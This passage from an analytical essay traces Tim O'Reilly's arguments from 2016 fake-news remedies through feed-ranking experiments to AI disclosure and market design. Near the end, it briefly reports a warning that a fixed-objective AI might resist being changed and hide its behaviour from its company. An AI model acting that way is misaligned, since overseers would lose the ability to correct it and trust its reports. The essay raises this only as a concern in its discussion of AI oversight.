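The real discussion of Uber began with a statement that liability insurance for passengers should be mandatory in private uberX cars. About 1,700 people took part over four weeks. They soon divided into supporters and opponents of regulation, with no more than 33 percent on either side, and began writing statements that might attract wider support. In the end, 95 percent, across all groups, agreed that the government should use the occasion to challenge the taxi industry to improve its management and quality control. Uber agreed to give the minister its international liability insurance policy and to coach its drivers to register and obtain professional licences. It was also willing to pay permit fees and transport taxes if the government legalised the service in some areas. The Taipei Taxi Association said it was willing to work with Uber's taxi service, and offered better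 service if the government let fares rise with demand.

This answers part of Farrell's question, since people who began on opposite sides found terms they could accept. But they were bargaining over regulations, and a government was there to act on the outcome. Whether the pope endorsed Trump is a factual question that compromise can't settle. A news feed that promoted whatever both parties liked would also demote accurate reports that embarrassed one of them. And the 95 percent statement was easy to support, because it was a request for taxi companies to improve and required almost nothing of anyone else.

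In November 2016 O'Reilly had asked only that Facebook get better at its job. In April 2018 he, Farrell and the political scientist Margaret Levi published *Mark Zuckerberg runs a nation-state, and he's the king* in Vox. They compared Facebook to a sovereign state whose code sets rules for more than 2 billion people, and they warned that its business model might make reform from within nearly impossible. H2O's online course book *Internet & Society* (2019) highlights their suggestion that the managers of powerful platforms should "tie their own hands" for the public's sake.

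### Reading before sharing

One of O'Reilly's simplest proposals in the book was to ask people who were about to share an article they had not opened, "Are you sure you want to share that link?" *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analyses more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and finds that people had not clicked on about 75 percent of the links they forwarded. Users shared without clicking more often when a post was politically extreme or matched their own views.

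Twitter tried such a prompt in June 2020, only with Android users, partly to discourage misinformation (Wagner 2020, *Read before you RT*). According to results quoted by Neowin that September (Neowin 2020), people opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the prompt, and opened them before retweeting 33 percent more often. Some then decided not to retweet. If Twitter users had previously opened about a quarter of the links they retweeted, as Facebook users did with the links they forwarded, a 33 percent rise would bring that share to about a third.

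The prompt changed behaviour without anyone having to decide what was true, but that does not show that it slowed false news. The Inquirer's *Twitter users on platform's 'read the news' prompts* pointed out that clicking on an article does not mean reading all of it. And a reader who opened the story about the pope would have found an article that agreed with its headline.

### Engagement as a measure of community

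In February 2017, Zuckerberg published a manifesto about using Facebook to rebuild communities. O'Reilly wrote later that year that engagement seemed the wrong fitness function for media funded by advertising, but "exactly the metric we want" for strengthening friendships, families and society. If Facebook could do this, and find an advertising model that supported the goal, he expected it to achieve more than any direct attempt to manage fake news. He also printed a caveat from Levi, who said that online groups work well for people who already share a pressing purpose, such as new parents or people with a serious illness, but that finding a common purpose among people who lack one is still an unsolved problem.

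In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or posts that got people talking to one another. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had warned that the change was rewarding outrage. An algorithm that ranks posts by their number of comments will promote furious arguments as well as friendly conversations. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a similar effect in controlled experiments, where people became more polarised and consumed more extreme material when a ranking both rewarded engagement and adapted to its audience.

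This is strong evidence against O'Reilly's hope that engagement could measure community. His condition about advertising was never tested, because Facebook changed what it counted but kept selling advertisements in the same way.

### Experiments with the feed

O'Reilly wrote that the question was how Facebook should curate the feed, not whether it should. One way to test this is to remove the ranking. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, did so by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In other experiments they removed reshared posts or political advertisements, or showed less from politically like-minded sources. According to the summary of these studies in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), none of the changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

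An experiment on X gave a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more. According to figures quoted from Gauthier and colleagues, they also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Trump as unacceptable. The algorithm showed more posts by activists and, as Nature Asia notes, demoted traditional news outlets. This is roughly the reverse of what O'Reilly's authority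 signals would do.

Moving people back to the chronological feed did not reverse the effect. Users had started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and those accounts' posts kept appearing in their feeds after it was turned off. This supports O'Reilly's view that ranking matters and that returning to the timeline does not solve the problem. It also suggests that fixing a bad ranking later may not undo its effects.

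Researchers have also changed the ranking without a platform's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint of a paper that Science published in 2025. A language model scored each political post on eight factors, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

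A week later, people who had seen fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The first estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reshares or time spent on X. Almost three quarters of the participants reported no effect on their experience of the site. The experiment supports O'Reilly's belief that better design can change outcomes with little loss of engagement. But it relied on the text of the posts, which he had said designers need not examine.

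Stray and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives. Add News, the alternative closest to O'Reilly's proposals, inserted enough articles from 95 credible and politically varied sources to make up as much as 15 percent of the feed. Diverse Approval, which resembled pol.is, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

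Across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Add News had one of the two clearest effects. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, although people who had Diverse Approval spent less time there. A feed that is better for society therefore does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. O'Reilly had predicted in 2017 that a search for "the intersection of truth and engagement" could lead Facebook to remarkable discoveries, and the overall result on X modestly supports him.

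However, neither Add News nor any other ranking improved people's knowledge of the news, and users of Add News reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that bad news is unpleasant and that the inserted articles may have displaced posts people valued. They also cite evidence that most users rarely encounter untrustworthy material. If so, removing it would change little for the average person. Bharat's circuit breaker could still be useful, because a hoax can reach many people while making up only a small part of what each of them sees.

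None of these experiments measured how far hoaxes spread, which is what O'Reilly most wanted to reduce. A browser extension changes the feed only for the person using it, so it cannot show whether publishers of false stories would earn less or find a way around the new rules. It also cannot change the platform's own software. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) comes closer to doing so by rebuilding X's published algorithm in a simulation and changing the layer that combines its scores, but a simulation cannot establish how real users would respond.

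### From fact-checkers to notes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users, as X does. A note appears only if people who have tended to disagree in the past rate it as helpful. Pol.is uses a similar method to find statements that opposing groups support. The rule builds Farrell's compromise into the system, but a false claim may never get a note if people judge it along party lines.

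The change in ranking matters more for O'Reilly's argument. Under the old programme, Facebook showed a story to fewer people once fact-checkers had rated it false. Notes carry no such penalty. Meta thus kept a form of flagging but gave up demotion based on fact-checks, and moved back towards Zuckerberg's 2016 hope that users would police the site themselves. Notes may still help the people who read them, but in a 2026 study they did not detectably reduce later misleading posts by the users they corrected (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*).

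## 2017 to 2026: the same argument applied to AI

In late 2016, O'Reilly was writing about the stock market as well as Facebook. A list of his articles at O'Reilly Media dates "Wall Street Made Me Do It" to 1 December, six days before "How I Detect Fake News". Over the next year he connected the two subjects. He thought Facebook's software had done what its designers told it to do, and that the problem was their instructions. He came to believe the same of financial markets, corporations and AI.

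### Financial markets as a badly directed algorithm

O'Reilly applied the argument to AI himself in a talk that Edge, an online magazine of ideas, published in October 2017 as *Reality is an Activity of the Most August Imagination*. He said that Google's fitness function was relevance and Facebook's was engagement, which had gone wrong with fake news. The economy, he said, was optimising for shareholder value, and he suggested that "in some ways financial markets are that rogue AI" people such as Elon Musk had been warning about.

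O'Reilly told the history in *Our Skynet Moment*, a chapter of his book *WTF?* named after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. After the Second World War, Western governments managed their economies for full employment. Wages and prices pushed each other up, and from the 1970s governments aimed for low inflation instead. In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that the social responsibility of business was to increase its profits. Six years later Michael Jensen and William Meckling pointed out that managers may put their own interests ahead of the owners', and companies took this as a reason to pay managers mainly in shares. O'Reilly thought all three economists meant well.

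One result that troubled O'Reilly was the share buyback. A company that earns $100 million a year and has 100 million shares earns $1 per share. If it spends spare cash on buying back 10 million shares, the same profit comes to $1.11 per share. Investors who pay 20 times earnings would then value a share at about $22 instead of $20, although the company sells no more than before. O'Reilly wanted people to talk about "fake growth" as well as "fake news". He cited the economist William Lazonick, who found that Fortune 500 companies spent $3.4 trillion on buybacks between 2004 and 2013, or 51 percent of their profits. Dividends took another 35 percent.

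The comparison between the news feed and the stock market is limited because Facebook's engineers can change what the feed rewards, whereas nobody controls the stock market's objective. O'Reilly also made his claim hard to test. When Laura Tyson, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, reminded him that small businesses provide most jobs, he took this as a sign that the ideal of maximum profit had spread far beyond the stock market. His better evidence comes from organisations with other forms of ownership. The outdoor retailer REI belongs to its customers and returns its profits to them, and he reported that it consistently grew faster than its publicly traded competitors.

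O'Reilly applied the idea to AI in an interview shortly before the book came out, *Episode 51* of Voices in AI. He called the danger "the Mickey and the broomsticks problem", after the Disney cartoon in which enchanted brooms obey a careless order until the room floods. An AI pioneer had told him about investing in a company that would eliminate 30 percent of call-centre jobs, and O'Reilly asked why the company did not use AI to improve the service instead. He thought AI with goals of its own was a remote prospect, and repeated the AI researcher Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about it was like fearing overpopulation on Mars. O'Reilly was still developing the idea of fitness functions in 2018, when he discussed the economy with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson in *Evolving the New Economy*.

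### Overseers who share the machine's reward

O'Reilly begins *We Have Already Let the Genie Out of the Bottle* (Rockefeller Foundation, July 2020) with a childhood piggy bank that sorted coins by size. Vending machines worked in much the same way, and teenagers could fool them with a metal slug of the right size and weight because the machines didn't measure a coin's value. He described search engines, spam filters and news feeds as sorting machines too, with hundreds of features to check and many more people trying to cheat. The comparison also fits signals he had recommended in 2016, such as a site's age and links. Like a coin's diameter, they usually accompany the real thing but can be faked.

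He then divided the governance of these systems into microgovernance, the constant work of improving the algorithms as new information and new tricks appear, and macrogovernance, the choice of the outcome they should produce. He thought technology companies had become good at improving algorithms but still struggled to choose outcomes, and he counted Facebook's progress against fake news as microgovernance. He did not mention his 2016 essays here, but by this division nearly everything he had proposed in them was microgovernance, including all six checks on a story.

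In the 2020 essay, O'Reilly also raised a harder question for Facebook: what could it do if greater engagement turned out to be bad for its users? The company's value depends on growth in users and usage. He therefore doubted that promises to consider employees, customers and society would change much while companies still aimed for profit.

In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, O'Reilly (2023) explained why human supervision does not solve the problem of getting AI to pursue what people actually want, known as the alignment problem. He borrowed the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs", which already pursue one goal at the expense of others. Human executives and boards supervise corporations, but O'Reilly wrote that we have "given the humans the same reward function as the machine", because companies pay these people partly in share options.

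An invented example shows how strong this reward can be. An executive holds options to buy 100,000 shares at $50 each, and the shares trade at $60, so exercising the options today would bring in $1 million. A proposed change would make the company's news feed healthier but less engaging, and the share price would fall to $52. Shareholders would lose 13 percent, while the executive's gain from the options would fall by 80 percent, to $200,000.

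O'Reilly supports the general claim with a list of disasters, such as the marketing of the painkiller OxyContin, whose maker lobbied regulators to limit the warnings planned for doctors. These cases show that oversight can fail badly, but not how often it fails or how much of the failure comes from the way companies pay their executives.

O'Reilly expected AI to inherit the objectives of the companies that make it, and called for research on training models to satisfy several goals at once. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had told him that humans "satisfice" rather than optimise, using the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Profit would then be a constraint to meet instead of a goal to maximise. For example, three designs for a feed might earn 100, 70 and 30 and benefit users by 20, 60 and 80. A company that maximises profit would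 choose the design that earns 100. A company that needs to earn 50 to stay in business, and otherwise tries to benefit its users, would choose the one that earns 70.

This improves on the weighted sum that O'Reilly's 2017 remedy suggested, in which enough engagement can make up for almost any lack of truth. If a feed has to meet a minimum standard of accuracy, engagement can't make up for missing it. But someone still has to decide how much profit is enough, and in most companies that person holds share options and so gains from higher profit.

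### Search results that give way to advertising

O'Reilly had said Facebook should learn from Google. By 2020 he was quoting Brin and Page's own warning about search engines that sell advertisements, and he wrote that Google had gradually blurred the line between advertisements and results. In 2022 he collected examples from shopping and travel searches in *Ads Crowding Out Organic on Google*, calling the set "unscientific but illustrative".

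The theory behind these examples came from economics. O'Reilly reviewed a book by the economist Mariana Mazzucato in 2018 and then began working with her on what they called algorithmic rents, according to his archive, *AI, Algorithms, Antitrust, and the Economy*. *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (O'Reilly, 2024) defines an economic rent as income above the competitive rate that someone collects because of an advantage in ownership, information or power. With Mazzucato and the economist Ilan Strauss, O'Reilly developed the idea into a theory of "algorithmic attention rents", which platforms extract by controlling what users see. *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, which the three wrote together, argues that platforms become more able to do this as they grow.

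His clearest example is Amazon, whose search software once ranked products by a combination of low price, good reviews and similar merits. O'Reilly cites a finding by the research firm Marketplace Pulse that only four of the first 20 products a shopper sees are ranked this way, and the rest are advertisements. His own research group found that users still tend to click on whatever comes first. The advertised products they clicked on most were 17 percent more expensive, and Amazon's own ranking placed them 33 percent lower.

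Suppose a kettle costs $16 to make and deliver and sells for $20, which leaves the seller $4. The kettle used to appear at the top of Amazon's results because it was good, but the seller now has to pay Amazon $2 in advertising per sale to keep it there. If the price rises to $21, the buyer pays $1 more and the seller earns $1 less, which together cover Amazon's $2. Not every advertising fee is a rent in this sense, since a new seller with no reviews may gain from being able to buy attention. O'Reilly allows for this. He did not object to Google's advertisements when they ran beside the search results, but he did when they began to replace those results.

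He thought Google and Amazon had changed because of pressure from financial markets, not because worse people had taken over. Markets reward growth and punish any slowdown, and by about 2013 most American adults who were going to use the internet already did, so the companies had to make more money from their existing users. Social Science Space's *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is Pointing* (2024), an article on the same research, says that the problems of social media and search were "never an engineering issue, but one of financial incentives".

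In 2016, Farrell complained that O'Reilly was treating fake news as an engineering problem. Seven years later, O'Reilly's own research group rejected the engineering explanation of what had gone wrong, but it turned to economics more than to the political disagreements that had concerned Farrell.

### Accounting standards for AI

O'Reilly's call for disclosure also began with the older platforms. His archive lists an article from December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, in which he asked technology companies to report how they make money from data and which operating measures guide their decisions. Financial reports did not give investors enough information. In the last quarter of 2023, for instance, Amazon's online sales revenue grew by 9 percent and its advertising revenue by 27 percent. Investors could see that advertising was growing faster, but not what had happened to the search results.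 They could have seen this if Amazon had regularly reported the share of first-page results that are advertisements.

O'Reilly applied the argument to AI in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (dated 14 April 2023 in his archive). He based his proposal on Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the detailed rules that American companies follow in their financial reports. An independent body would write similar standards for AI, government agencies would enforce them, and auditors would check the reports from inside the companies. The standards would start from the measures that companies already use. He pointed out that medieval merchants developed bookkeeping to manage their own businesses, long before any government required it. AI companies likewise collect data on how people use their models, attack the models to find weaknesses and adjust them in response, but regulators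 see little of this.

*One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025), an earlier essay reposted with a new foreword, describes how American accounting standards developed. After the crash of 1929, the American accountants' institute identified good practices that businesses already followed. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 then required companies that sold shares to the public to report truthfully and regularly, but left the details to the accountants. Banks and investors also began to rely on the reports, so the government did not have to do all the checking. The profession did not hand the task of setting standards to a single central body until 1973, 39 years after the second law. AI companies would change beyond recognition several times over such a period.

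Parts of this proposal resemble the November 2016 essay, although O'Reilly does not say that one grew out of the other. In both, he wanted companies to share good practice and pointed to the fight against spam as a model. In 2016 he wanted them to share what they knew with one another to defeat people who were gaming them all, whereas in 2023 he wanted them to report to regulators and the public too, because the companies themselves might be the problem.

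This kind of disclosure also avoids some of the problem Facebook raised when it kept its definition of misleading headlines secret, because spammers would learn little from the number of such headlines that got through. O'Reilly did not specify which figures companies should publish and which they should show only to auditors.

In 2024 he and Strauss started the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, to work out such a system. They argue that most efforts to govern AI concentrate on what models can do and neglect the risks that come from competition for profits and market share. For example, a company might release a product too early, or identify a danger and spend too little on preventing it. According to the foreword to *One Year Later*, they struggled to find a standard language for disclosures because the technology was so new, and "didn't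 get very far initially".

In October 2025, Strauss and O'Reilly proposed in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require companies to disclose AI incidents and risks. The SEC already requires public companies to report anything material, meaning important to investors. Under the proposal, private companies that raise very large sums, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have to meet similar standards. The SEC would define material AI incidents, including major failures and significant changes to safety guardrails. Companies would report these as they happened and describe every year how they manage AI risks, and the SEC would prosecute false claims.

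### What disclosure leaves out

One objection is that publishing a bad objective does not change it. Backstrom told reporters in 2013 that Facebook relied on engagement, and the company kept using the measure for years. O'Reilly answers that disclosure comes first and rules follow. Once regulators know which practices work, they can require them. He also thinks early figures are valuable as a record of what a good service looks like, so that people can see when a company starts to turn against its users.

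That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on a regulator willing to act. O'Reilly himself writes in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* that corporations resist regulation and that there is little hope of good AI unless corporate objectives change.

The 2025 plan relies on investors to read the reports and respond to them, a further difficulty that Strauss and O'Reilly do not discuss. In 2017 O'Reilly had blamed investors' demands for much of what was wrong with the economy. If an AI companion keeps lonely people talking for four hours a day, an accurate report of that figure may raise the company's share price. Journalists, courts and legislators would see the figure too, and Strauss and O'Reilly hope this would give democratic institutions some leverage. They concede that "No disclosure regime will fix every AI risk".

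Some harms would not appear in the reports because companies do not measure them. O'Reilly raised this problem in 2023, citing the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had noted that harms to society as a whole call for a longer view and broader measurement than companies usually undertake. O'Reilly replied that such harms are hard to foresee. He asked whether a pause in building assembly lines in 1908 would have helped anyone anticipate the changes that mass production brought. This is a fair objection to trying to predict everything in advance, but Narayanan was concerned with measurement, and a society can measure a harm it failed to predict. A merchant kept accounts to see whether the business was making money, but an AI company has no such reason to count the people it harms who are not its customers.

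He gave a better reply in August 2023, in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Tim O'Reilly on the Attention Economy*. He said that regular reports would also show what companies were failing to measure, and that a company could report how many people use its AI to do bad things as easily as any other statistic. This would work for known kinds of misuse, but the standard form would have no entry for a harm that nobody has thought of, so the reports would not show that companies were failing to measure it.

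O'Reilly's approach also assumes that companies can control the systems they report on. He wrote of AI systems in 2023 that "For now, at least, they do what they are told". In 2025 he and Strauss contrasted the risk of rogue models with the risks of market competition and said that only the competition risks belonged in company filings. The two are hard to separate, because competition can push a company to release a model that it does not fully control. O'Reilly had taken loss of control more seriously in 2020. Drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he warned that a self-aware AI with a single fixed objective might try to stop people from changing it, or even from noticing that it needed changing. A company could not report accurately on a system that hid its behaviour from the company.

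### From disclosure to market design

By March 2026 O'Reilly thought the chance to write disclosure into AI regulation had passed. In *The Missing Mechanisms of the Agentic Economy*, which O'Reilly Media published that month, he called the failure productive because it had made him and Strauss look for other ways to influence companies. In an "agentic economy", AI agents find information, use services and buy things for people.

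They turned first to protocols, the agreed ways computer systems exchange information. When a browser asks for a web page, it also sends a short description of itself, and the server may respond differently to different programs. O'Reilly calls this a functional disclosure. The information is part of the transaction, so nobody has to file a report. He also says the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI models to other software, made it less likely that one company would control the market.

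From there he moved to mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts with the result people want and works backwards to rules that would produce it. Its founder, Leonid Hurwicz, saw that people will not reliably reveal what they know unless it is in their interest. This is a serious problem for any system of mandatory disclosure, which helps explain why O'Reilly went beyond disclosure. His favourite example is YouTube's Content ID. Music companies had demanded that YouTube take down videos that used their songs without permission, and YouTube offered to help them earn money from the videos instead. A music company gains whenever the system recognises one of its songs. It is much harder to say who would gain in the same way when a system recognises a hoax, so this solution would not transfer easily to fake news.

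His recent work focuses more on how people who create knowledge will earn a living from it. In June 2026 he and Strauss held a gathering in Berkeley, *Market Design and the AI Economy*, where one of the questions was what exchange of value would sustain existing publishers and encourage new work. In November he published *Human-Pilled*, subtitled "The Bitter Lesson meets Architectures of Participation". The bitter lesson is the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. "Architecture of participation" is O'Reilly's older term for a system designed so that users can contribute to it.

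In the March essay, though, O'Reilly returns to ranking and to the Google he admired in 2016. AI agents will have to choose among an enormous number of services, and he wants them to have something like Google's original search, which used hundreds of signals and took no account of who was paying. He gives the example of ChatGPT showing a user a Booking.com widget rather than one from Airbnb. OpenAI says commercial considerations play no part in such choices, but O'Reilly is skeptical. To check, an outsider would need OpenAI to disclose which services ChatGPT had considered and any payments those services had made.
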